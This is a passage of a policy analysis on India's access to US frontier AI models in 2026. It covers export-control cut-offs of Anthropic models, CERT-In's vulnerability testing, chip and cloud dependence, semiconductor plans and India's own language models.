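In the meantime the government told the financial sector and two cybersecurity bodies, including the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), to strengthen the defences of banks, power grids and telecom networks. cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) mentions reports that unauthorised users had briefly reached Mythos through private online forums. If the reports are correct, attackers might have been able to use the model while Indian banks could not.

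By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing sensitive financial and government software for weaknesses that Mythos might expose. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) cites unnamed officials as saying that Infosys wanted to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. It is unclear whether either company had access to Mythos. Officials said a week later that the big Indian IT services companies were not in the programme, so both probably used other tools.

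Bhandari argues that India was excluded because it lacked the safety institutes, testing frameworks and secure corporate systems that might have earned it early access, and that its large market did not make up for this. The programme's only British member was a safety institute, which supports his argument. But when Anthropic enlarged the programme in June, it described a different criterion: it looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Several Indian banks and public systems would easily meet that criterion.

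### The places India won just before the order

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 unnamed countries. The next day, senior Indian officials said that several Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance had received access, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). They put the number in single digits. Sources told the news site Metro Vaartha that the group included both government agencies and private firms, but would not name any.

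Project Glasswing therefore nominally included Indian organisations before 12 June, but it is less clear whether any of them had used the model. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic "will grant" access. The order came ten days later.

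The order covered Mythos 5 and did not name its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so organisations that already had Preview could in principle have kept it. Yet in July MeitY's S. Krishnan was still asking for entry to Project Glasswing and spoke as though the government had no Mythos model. The most likely explanation is that officials in early June were describing places in the programme, and that the government bodies, at least, had not yet started work. The order may have taken away an opportunity that a few Indian organisations had only just won.

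### What US officials told India in June

Krishnan raised the cut-off in Washington on 25 June, at the second Pax Silica summit. India had joined the group in February. ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, said at the time that members were rejecting "weaponised dependency". India's membership did not exempt it from the order less than four months later.

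Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that US officials had said access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, Seth, 2026). After demanding that there be no "abrupt cutoffs", he told ANI that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

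The first version protects only access that India already has. It would cover a company using Fable 5, once the model became available again, but would not help CERT-In get Mythos 5. The second version sounds broader, but its scope depends on who counts as a trusted partner, and neither Krishnan nor the Americans published a list.

*US-India AI Talks* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying that the two countries understood each other and that the US intended to continue "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models". He said the aim was to keep power grids and other critical infrastructure safe in the US, India and other trusted partners. He called the discussions too sensitive for the public, and his account contained no promise against cut-offs. At the summit, he did not answer questions about Anthropic from The National, but he said the US had been careful with its most advanced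 models so that friends and partners would not be attacked (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

This is a sensible reason to delay a general release, since everyone gets time to repair their software, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model from a national cybersecurity agency, which needs it to find out what to repair.

There is no sign that the assurance was written down or is binding. Krishnan called it an "understanding" that US officials "certainly mentioned", and neither government has published a text. He did not say which officials had given it. Helberg works for the State Department, but the Commerce Department issued the June order, so even a firm promise from him would not have bound the officials who write such orders.

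In its letter of 30 June, however, Commerce reserved the option of reimposing the controls. Unnamed Indian officials told ANI the same day that the US was working on an approval process and wanted to place some restrictions on AI before it spread widely. Krishnan had also heard in Washington that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. Such a review would reduce the risk of an abrupt withdrawal, since officials would raise their objections before anyone depended on the model, but it could also make Indian users wait longer for each new one.

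The summit did produce an AI declaration. The 35 economies that signed it committed to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration concerns domestic AI regulation and would not stop Washington withdrawing a model from foreigners. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America notes criticism of Pax Silica as non-binding, unfocused and centred on the US. He still considers it the best available grouping of its kind, but finds few tangible results so far.

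### Testing government code with other models

By early July, MeitY had begun testing code in a "war room" at CERT-In, a controlled environment where officials used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. Krishnan called it a "dry run", according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). CERT-In would develop its procedures with the models it had and could move to Mythos once it had access.

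At a cybersecurity conference on 3 July, Krishnan gave a figure of 60–70% for the substitute models. No published test supports the figure, and reporters there interpreted it in different ways. Gupta quotes him as saying that the models are "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that existing models could carry out 60–70% of the testing exercise.

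If the 65% figure compares a model's capability with that of Mythos, the model might find 65 of every 100 flaws Mythos would find in a government tax portal. The 35 it missed would probably include the hardest to spot, which a well-equipped attacker could still use. If the figure describes the exercise, much of the 65% could be routine work, such as sorting results and checking repairs, and the figure would not show how many flaws the models had missed. Krishnan gave no count of flaws, so the figure is best treated as an official's rough estimate.

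The substitutes were probably American or Chinese. Nobody said they were Indian, and Gupta, who calls them "alternative frontier AI models", describes the effort to build Indian frontier models as separate work that was still under way. An American model reached through an API could become unavailable, as Fable 5 had.

Even so, the dry run was probably useful. Weaker public models had found every flaw in the Amazon report that set off the June order, so a substitute model can find real flaws. Anthropic has also said that finding flaws is no longer the slow part of cybersecurity. Checking them, telling the right people and installing fixes take longer, and CERT-In could practise all three steps without Mythos.

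Those later steps need staff and money. Krishnan said MeitY was encouraging government departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. This was not mandatory, and as he described it, the money would come from existing budgets. He did not say how much departments were already spending on cybersecurity, so it's hard to tell how big a change he was asking for.

### Case-by-case approval or a published list of trusted countries

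An Indian lawyer and an Indian consultant wanted a firmer commitment than a spoken assurance. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India "should not settle for discretionary access". He wanted the US to treat India as an ally or, failing that, to publish a framework for trusted partners based on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra, who co-founded the consultancy AI&Beyond, proposed tiers of eligible countries, modelled on US technology partnerships with NATO members and other close allies. He feared that case-by-case decisions would turn access to AI into a bargaining tool.

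The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, suggested a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the US. According to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), this would be a route for negotiating access to US models under agreed security conditions. The two governments have not adopted it.

On 12 June, the order imposed case-by-case approval. An Indian bank would have lost Fable 5 that night, because Anthropic had no time to get a licence to serve it and little chance of being granted one.

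A published tier would have helped the bank only if the US had put India on the list and promised not to override the list with a private letter. A rule based on citizenship would still have led to a worldwide shutdown, because Anthropic could not check nationality. The bank could have kept the model under a rule based on where a business is registered, which would also have been easier to apply.

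A US list of countries exempt from limits on AI models might not have included India. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed limits on AI chip exports that exempted eighteen countries, but not India. The Trump administration dropped the plan before it took effect. A similar list for AI models could have given India predictable access, but on worse terms than Japan or Britain. The June 2026 order treated all three countries alike.

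Tiers would have done even less for Mythos 5, because its licence requirement had ended on 30 June and a list of exempt countries would have had no effect. Gupta nonetheless writes that Washington kept its export restrictions on the model, and Krishnan was still calling US controls a hurdle on 13 July. Access still depended on Anthropic's own selection of partners and its informal coordination with US officials, so an agreement to open Mythos to India would have had to cover that informal process as well.

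For a model like Mythos, one advantage of case-by-case approval is that the US can approve a single agency it trusts without approving every company in India, and it is likely to agree to that sooner. A tier suits general-purpose models such as Fable 5, which thousands of Indian businesses might build into their software and need to plan around.

Krishnan complained about the abruptness of the restrictions, and a promise of advance notice would address that more directly than either scheme. Thirty days' notice would give most companies time to switch models. Washington would be reluctant to agree, because an official who thinks a model is dangerous will not want to leave it running for another month.

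India's alternatives to US models could also affect its standing with Washington. Bindra recommended Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen as cheaper to run on Indian computers, but warned that the US might read their widespread use as a geopolitical signal. The threat of switching gives India some bargaining power, but carried too far, it could make India look less like a trusted partner.

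### Access and agreements by December 2026

On 3 November, nearly seven months after Anthropic introduced the first version of Mythos, unnamed IT ministry sources told the news agency PTI that CERT-In had gained access to the model and would start experimenting with it. They did not say which version CERT-In had. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes the sources as saying CERT-In would route tests through the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

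The report's sources are anonymous, but it is credible because they came from the ministry responsible for CERT-In. A month later, when Anthropic announced new plans for India, PTI also reported that the company was already working with the agency on AI-based cyber defence. No results from CERT-In's tests have been published, and neither government has explained how the access came about or on what terms the US could end it. In practice, India received the discretionary access that Narendran had advised it not to settle for.

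Most Indian users don't need Mythos, and they get American models on ordinary commercial terms. Lakshmi T reports that they can use the locally processed version of Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models. Washington does not appear to have withdrawn another general-purpose model from Indian users since June. That is consistent with the assurance Krishnan described, but it is weak evidence that the assurance works, because Washington may have had no reason to break it.

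The main new agreement was on supply chains: the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which India signed with the US and other countries in mid-November. Helberg said it covered semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). He did not list access to AI models, and as of early December the two governments do not appear to have signed anything that guarantees it.

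Meanwhile, Anthropic was expanding its work with the Indian government. On 3 December it announced an applied AI lab in India, due to open by early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reports that the first projects could include government portals. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026) describes the lab as the next step in work that already includes modernising citizen services.

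The lab could help Indian officials work more closely with Anthropic and learn earlier what its models can do, but it would not protect them from a cut-off. The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar order could stop the lab's Indian engineers from using the models they were hired to work with. If government portals depended on those models by then, a cut-off would also affect the people using the portals.

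## How much of the hardware and software India can control

An AI service in India needs chips, software to run them, a data centre with power, a company to operate the machines, and a model's weights. A foreign government could interfere with any of these. An order against a model's owner can stop a service the same night, as it did in June 2026, but a ban on selling chips to India could take years to do as much damage.

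| Layer | Who supplies India | What a foreign government could stop | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly Nvidia, then AMD, Intel and others | New sales, spare parts and repairs | Months or years later |
| Software for the chips | Mostly Nvidia | Updates, support and new licences | Gradually |
| Data centres and power | Indian and American companies, using India's grid | Imported equipment | At new sites first |
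| Cloud operators | American companies such as Amazon, and Indian ones such as Yotta and Jio | Services run by its own companies | The same day |
| Model weights | The developers of each model | Access to closed models, and future open releases | The same day for closed models |

### Chips already installed and chips still to buy

Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, supplied most of the GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's pool, so the US government could stop nearly all new supply with one rule.

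The chips already in Indian data centres would normally keep working, because running a GPU does not require the manufacturer's approval each time. Repairs would become harder, since providers get replacement parts from the manufacturer or its dealers. For a while, providers could use machines left idle by weak demand as spares, though fewer will be available if they sell their spare capacity abroad.

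The ban could not immediately disable chips already installed in India, but they would eventually become obsolete. Sahdev estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. By that estimate, chips installed in 2025 would be outdated towards the end of the decade and close to scrap around 2033. Companies training large models would suffer first, because old chips make each new model slower and more expensive to train. A bank using a small model to answer customers could keep using the same machines for years.

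A chip ban would immediately affect any project whose chips had not yet arrived. In August 2026 the engineering company Larsen & Toubro announced an order to build what it called India's largest single AI cluster, with 10,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs, at its Chennai campus. Lakshmi T puts the order's value at Rs 10,000–15,000 crore, which is about equal to or more than the Mission's entire five-year outlay. If the US blocked the chips before delivery, the buildings would be of little use.

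India's main response has been to secure more GPUs. Unnamed officials told Business Standard in October 2026 that the latest bidding round would add 10,000. They said the government would buy five years of time on them in advance and allocate it to applicants. Previously, it paid only when an approved user ran a job. At the average bid of Rs 115 an hour, running 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's Rs 4,563 crore computing budget. The government would therefore need lower bids, fewer hours or more money.

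Buying computing time in advance gives India a firmer claim on the machines and gives providers a reason to invest, but it would not help if the chips never arrived.

### The software that runs the chips

Programmers usually control Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's software platform, and libraries built on it. Business Today reports that Sarvam trained its leading models with two Nvidia frameworks, Megatron-LM and NeMo. Nvidia publishes the source code of both, so Indian engineers could maintain their own copies, but CUDA is proprietary.

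Installed copies would probably keep working after a ban on new software, but problems would build up over months as security flaws went unpatched and new models required newer versions.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research considers this dependence deeper than the dependence on chips. Developers learn Nvidia's tools and tune their programs to them, which makes switching suppliers "slow, costly and operationally risky". Indian teams can practise on the AMD and Intel chips in the Mission's pool. That protects them if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of chips, but not if a US order covers all three companies.

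Bhandari sees an opening for new suppliers because some hardware start-ups now make AI chips that can work with software written for CUDA. If this approach succeeds, an Indian chip would not need entirely new software. Bhandari admits that the approach is at an early stage, and without compatibility an Indian GPU could work perfectly and still have few users.

### Data centres and power

India has the most control over data-centre buildings and their electricity. Its installed data-centre capacity grew from 375 megawatts (MW) in 2020 to about 1,575 MW in August 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026). These figures cover all data centres, most of which do ordinary computing.

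If each of the Mission's GPUs uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 38,000 of them draw 57 MW, less than 4% of that total. The first phase of the Chennai project has 250 MW, and 10,000 B300s would use perhaps 20 MW, so it has enough power for many more.

A foreign government can't switch off India's grid, but it could hold up imported equipment, which would delay new sites and eventually make old ones harder to repair. The Indian companies VVDN Technologies, Kaynes Technology and Avalon Technologies already assemble servers, and the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) has designed a server platform for AI called Rudra, according to ProKerala's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). Local assembly makes repairs easier, but AI servers built in India still need imported GPUs.

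Local opposition may slow construction more than anything a foreign government does. Lakshmi T reports that residents of Thane, near Mumbai, have opposed an Amazon data centre over noise, heat and power, and that protesters in Visakhapatnam have asked who benefits from the construction there.

### Why a US model running in India can still be withdrawn

On 5 October 2026, Anthropic began processing Claude requests inside India through Amazon Bedrock. In August, Lakshmi T had described this as already running, but Anthropic had only promised it then, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A few companies, including Reliance, tested it before the launch. Previously, Amazon could send an Indian customer's request to its data centres around the world, according to HKU SPACE's copy of an Amazon post, *Access Anthropic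 Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*.

Suppose a bank in Pune sends a loan application to Claude through Amazon's Indian endpoint. A server in India runs the model and returns the answer without the data leaving the country. The model's weights are also on that server, but the bank has no copy of them. Amazon controls the server, and Anthropic decides who may use the model. If the US government ordered either company to stop, that company could disable the service.

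Both companies are American, so the server's location makes no difference. An Indian court might find that they had broken a contract, but a court case would not restore the service immediately.

Anthropic's launch announcement named Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 among the models available locally, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI already had a similar service. Amazon has run two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, from Mumbai and Hyderabad since 18 August, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026).

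Local processing will probably make India more dependent on these models. Amazon's head in India, Sandeep Dutta, said that for regulated industries, where data is kept determines whether AI remains a trial or goes into full use. With data processed locally, banks and public bodies can build Claude into more important work. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant-payment network, is already using Claude to build AiNxt, a platform for AI agents. The corporation has not said that payments depend on Claude.

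On 2 December Amazon offered to install and operate hardware in a customer's own building. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes these installations as "AI Factories", for which the customer provides space and power. Claude can now run on them. Amazon suggests that the agencies in a national sovereign AI programme could share one. It names potential customers including the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, but no Indian organisation.

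The system is designed so that Amazon's staff cannot see what customers ask or what Claude answers. This helps protect a ministry against spying but does little to protect it against a cut-off. A ministry that relies on Amazon to operate the equipment would struggle to keep Claude running without Amazon's help, even if the machines were in its own building.

Indian operators such as Yotta and E2E Networks are safer in this respect because Washington cannot simply order them to disconnect a customer. They do not have Claude's weights, but they can offer open-weight or Indian models. The teams behind the Mission's 20 chosen foundation models keep the intellectual property, according to a reply to Parliament reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Those weights will therefore belong to Indian companies and research groups, not to the state.

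### US chip controls and India

The US restrictions on advanced chip sales in 2022 targeted China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set broader limits that also covered India.

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies in Tier 1 could buy chips almost freely, while applications for Tier 3, which included China, faced a presumption of denial. India was in Tier 2 with most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that Tier 2 countries faced caps on chip imports, and that these caps could rise if providers met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules. Applications within the caps had a presumption of approval.

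An Indian start-up wanting a few dozen GPUs would probably have noticed little. A company planning a very large cluster might have needed American approval for its security arrangements. Bhandari notes that the higher limits also required assurances between governments, and he doubts India had the diplomatic and regulatory capacity to negotiate those assurances easily.

The rule also required authorisation to export the weights of the most advanced models. Unless an exception applied, a US company could have needed permission to copy those weights to a server in India. In that case, serving the model from India would have depended on export policy from the start.

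The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies never had to comply with it. Two days before the 15 May compliance date, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

It then took a long time to do so. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

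The GAO's finding covered only Commerce's announcement that it would stop enforcing the rule. The GAO considered the planned rescission incomplete, so it could not yet decide on it. Bhandari reads the decision more broadly, as requiring Commerce to submit the rescission to Congress before it can take effect.

According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the Commerce Department planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met that date. Reviving a rule still on the books is easier than writing a new one, but this administration is unlikely to revive a policy it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

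Lakshmi T reports that a trade deal with the US early in 2026 eased India's access to advanced semiconductors and AI chips. The US Commerce Department's new rule of 16 November on chip sales to data centres abroad shows that the terms can change again. Miller & Chevalier also sees the US using export controls more often as a tool of foreign policy, so a dispute unrelated to AI could disrupt India's supply.

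### How far the approved GPU hours would go

By August 2026, the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9,318,000) GPU hours for 237 projects. The advertised pool of 38,000 GPUs could supply these in about ten days (245 hours). The Press Information Bureau put the pool at more than 45,000 GPUs in June 2026, which would reduce the time to under nine days (207 hours).

The calculation makes two false assumptions, that every GPU is equally fast and that each runs day and night. An official quoted by Business Standard gave example prices of Rs 57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 and Rs 168 for AMD's MI300X, a gap that partly reflects differences in the chips' performance. The calculation also uses the hours the government approved, and some projects may have used fewer.

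More importantly, the total probably leaves out the big awards to model builders, and therefore most of the computing the Mission has agreed to subsidise. In a brief supported by Amazon's cloud business, the Indian Institute of Science's Centre for Society and Policy (2026) reports that the Mission had committed Rs 439.6 crore in subsidies by November 2025. It gives prices of about Rs 116 an hour for lower-tier chips and Rs 150 for the best ones, with a subsidy of up to 40%. At the full 40%, the government would pay Rs 46 to Rs 60 an hour, and Rs 439.6 crore would cover roughly 730 to 950 lakh hours.

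That is eight to ten times the number given to Parliament nine months later, and it would occupy 38,000 GPUs for about 80 to 104 days.

Three months of full use is a more plausible estimate than ten days, but it still leaves many chips idle over a year. A ban on new chips would therefore not be an immediate problem for most of the 237 projects. It would matter far more to the few companies that need thousands of fast GPUs connected in one place, because the Mission's pool is divided among many providers and chip types.

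### Computers the government owns

The Indian government's own AI computers are much smaller than the pool it subsidises. The main one is AIRAWAT, which C-DAC runs in Pune. Together with an older machine, PARAM Siddhi-AI, it has a peak speed of about 410 petaflops for AI work. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

The government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi, belonging to the National Informatics Centre, which runs government IT. The reply to Parliament in August did not name the supplier or chips, or give a delivery date.

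It also left out the precision (how many digits the machine uses in each calculation), which greatly affects speed. AI work usually needs less precision than scientific computing, so it runs faster. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can reach about one petaflop, and a B300 more than twice that.

| System | Who operates it | Peak AI speed (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| AIRAWAT with PARAM Siddhi-AI | C-DAC, a government body | 0.41 |
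| System ordered for Delhi | National Informatics Centre, presumably | 1.1 |
| Chennai cluster of 10,000 B300s | Private | More than 20 (estimate) |
| Mission's pool of 38,000 GPUs | Private providers | About 38 if every chip matched an H100 (estimate) |

If the Delhi system's speed refers to 16-bit calculations, the system is about as fast as 1,100 H100s, or 3% of the pool. One private cluster in Chennai would be about twenty times as fast as the Delhi system.

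The Delhi system would still be useful if India were cut off. The government could run open-weight or Indian models on it for tax offices, courts or cyber defence without needing a cloud company's permission. A machine of that size can serve many users even if it is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. India would control how the system is used, but its chips will almost certainly be foreign, so replacing it would depend on foreign suppliers.

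India also has a programme of scientific supercomputers, which had 34 machines with a combined speed of 35 petaflops in March 2025. These are usually rated at a higher numerical precision, so the table omits their speeds.

### What Semicon 2.0 will build

The government has committed far more money to chips than to AI. On 15 July 2026 the Cabinet approved Rs 1,27,500 crore for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its semiconductor programme, up from Rs 76,000 crore for the first. The new outlay is about twelve times that of the IndiaAI Mission.

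PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists what the money is for:

- chip design, including designs that Indian companies own
- the machines, chemicals and gases that chip factories use
- more fabs, the factories that make chips from silicon and other materials
- packaging plants, which put finished chips into protective cases, connect them and test them
- research into more advanced manufacturing
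- training engineers

Besides new inventions, the equipment scheme covers research centres, raw materials and the assembly of refurbished machines, according to the India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Ecosystem*. The government hopes the whole programme will attract about Rs 4 lakh crore of investment and lead to Rs 2 lakh crore of production, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026). As with the Mission, yearly budgets will determine how quickly the public money arrives.

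Nine of the twelve plants approved in the first phase are for packaging. The others are a silicon fab, a fab for silicon carbide (a material used in power electronics) and a display factory. Micron started commercial production at its packaging plant on 28 February 2026, Kaynes on 31 March and CG Semi on 4 July. In July Bhandari did not yet count Micron's plant as commercial-scale, possibly because its first commercial output was small. By November Amitesh Kumar Sinha, the head of the India Semiconductor Mission, counted five plants in production.

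Tata's silicon fab at Dholera in Gujarat is due to open in 2028, but it will not make advanced AI chips. Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more circuits into the same space. India is starting with 28 to 110 nanometres. In Electronics For You's *Nodes Above 28nm Should Enter Commercial Production By 2028*, Sinha expects the 28-nanometre chips only by 2029. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, uses a 4-nanometre-class process.

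None of the other approved plants will make AI processors either. The government expects the twelve plants to serve industries such as cars, consumer appliances, telecommunications and aerospace. A carmaker that can buy simple controllers from Gujarat would be less exposed to a crisis in Taiwan, but the plants would not protect AI companies from a shortage of AI processors.

Even with the plants, India will still rely heavily on imports for ordinary chips. MeitY's S. Krishnan said in 2025 that the five plants the government was then backing would, at peak output, meet only a small fraction of the $100 billion of chips India would need in 2030, according to Outlook Business' *India's Semiconductor Output to Meet Only a Fraction of 2030 Demand*.

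Packaging is India's most likely route into AI hardware. NITI Aayog's *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), published a month before the US order, prioritises advanced packaging, chip design and materials other than silicon. Bhandari also favours packaging and points out that US export controls mostly apply to other parts of the industry. Indian plants could eventually package AI chips made elsewhere, but they would still depend on others to supply the chips.

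### An Indian GPU

On 4 November 2026 Krishnan said in an interview that the government would use Semicon 2.0 to develop "a GPU chip of our own" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*). He expected this to take about 24 months, or until late 2028. He gave no performance target in the interview, and "GPU" can mean anything from a small graphics chip in a car to Nvidia's largest processors.

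A senior C-DAC official quoted in Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch* describes a more ambitious project, which aims for a 2-nanometre GPU that matches Nvidia's 2028 chips at half the cost. C-DAC would design it and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make it. Neither report makes clear whether Krishnan meant this project. If he did, he may have been referring to a finished design or a first sample, with products to follow two years later.

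Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi have got furthest with a working design. In September 2026 they announced what Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026) calls India's first indigenous micro-GPU. Its uses include embedded devices (small computers built into other products). The chip is a useful start for training designers, but it is far from replacing an H100.

India has many chip engineers. About 68,000 students have trained on professional design software, and 75 institutions had sent 211 designs for manufacture by April 2026. Manufacturers had made seven of those chips, the most advanced at 12 nanometres. India has no commercial fab that can make 12-nanometre chips, so that one must have been made abroad.

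A working GPU in two years is possible if the goal is modest. A first product is very unlikely to match Nvidia by 2030 at half the price, because Nvidia will keep improving its chips and has had nearly two decades to develop CUDA.

The C-DAC chip would also remain within reach of US export controls, because most professional chip-design software comes from American companies and TSMC's factories use American equipment. The US has enforced its controls on design software, as when Cadence Design Systems accepted $140 million in penalties and forfeitures after supplying a Chinese military university, according to Miller & Chevalier.

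US rules can cover products made in other countries with equipment derived from American technology. In June 2026 the US fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries had produced for China's Huawei. The products needed US licences because the plants used such equipment and Huawei was under US restrictions. No similar restriction covers C-DAC's project, but if Washington imposed one, TSMC might have to stop making an Indian-designed GPU. India would keep the design and the chips already delivered, but would have to find another factory able to make more.

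## The AI models India has built

India is years away from making an advanced AI chip, but several Indian teams have already trained language models on imported chips. If the US restricted American models again, Indian users could use the Indian models instead without any foreign company's permission, provided they were good enough.

### The 20 supported proposals

On 22 July 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that the government had identified 20 proposals for "indigenous sovereign" models, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). He said the small ones were specialised for fields such as healthcare and language technology. These labels are loose, because his list of notable models also included a video generator from Avataar and a speech-to-speech model from the start-up Gnani.

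The number of developers is less clear. Business Standard reports that 12 start-ups are building all 20 models, which would mean that the eight models added since the end of 2025 came from teams the government had already chosen. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam has put the number of start-ups with subsidised GPUs at about 20, though he may have been counting proposals.

The chosen teams get GPU time through the Mission's usual 40% subsidy, and Kumar said the government paid Sarvam nothing directly (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). The Mission also helps with related research expenses. Sarvam's discount ended in March 2026, according to *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026), so the company has had to find its own computing since then.

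By early December six teams had released models. An official told Business Standard in November that others, including Gnani, Fractal and Tech Mahindra, were working towards releases over the following 12 to 15 months, so some of the 20 may not appear until early 2028.

### The models released in 2026

| Model and developer | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
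| Sarvam 30B | February | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | Phone and chat agents |
| Sarvam 105B | February | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | Reasoning, coding and agent tasks |
| Param2 (BharatGen) | February | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | Text in 22 Indian languages and English |
| Varya (Avataar) | 12 June | 14 billion | – | Making and editing video |
| EKA-1 (Soket) | Early November | 26 billion | – | Banking, finance and cybersecurity |
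| Dhir 2B and 5B (ZenteiQ) | Early November | 2 and 5 billion | – | Document work without an internet connection |
| Chariot-1 (Chariot) | 26 November | 11 billion | 4 billion | Indian-language text, with a separate speech model |

Most of these language models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which a router picks a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Sarvam 105B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token. It therefore needs much less computation than an ordinary model of the same size, although it still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

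Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket and Chariot trained their language models from scratch instead of adapting someone else's. Sarvam's previous model, Sarvam M, was a modified version of the French model Mistral Small.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives the fullest account of how any of these teams built its models. Sarvam trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion. The training text included code, mathematics, general web pages and specialised knowledge, and a substantial share was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam generated some of the text with other AI models. The company then fine-tuned both models on example answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as code that runs correctly.

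All of this took place in India, on GPUs supplied through the Mission. Sarvam published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and sell them.

BharatGen has a much larger award than Sarvam, but its language models so far are smaller. Its first, PARAM-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and covered only Hindi and English. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, lists PARAM-1's successor, Param2, among the models that can call tools, for example to request a web search or run a program. BharatGen may have spent much of its award on work it has yet to release, so it is too early to compare value for money.

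Varya's main selling point is price. Video generators of this kind start with random noise and refine it in steps. Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, told The Pioneer that Varya needs 4 steps where others need 50. He said Rs 100 would buy 211 seconds of video, or about half a rupee a second. He also claimed that Varya is 27 times faster, but the reduction in steps explains only about a twelvefold speed-up, so the rest must come from other savings or from comparison with a slow rival.

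The November releases target narrower markets. Soket's chief executive said EKA-1 was tailored to Indian banking, finance and cybersecurity, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). ZenteiQ's two Dhir models can run offline on a phone, which would suit soldiers or village offices more than software companies.

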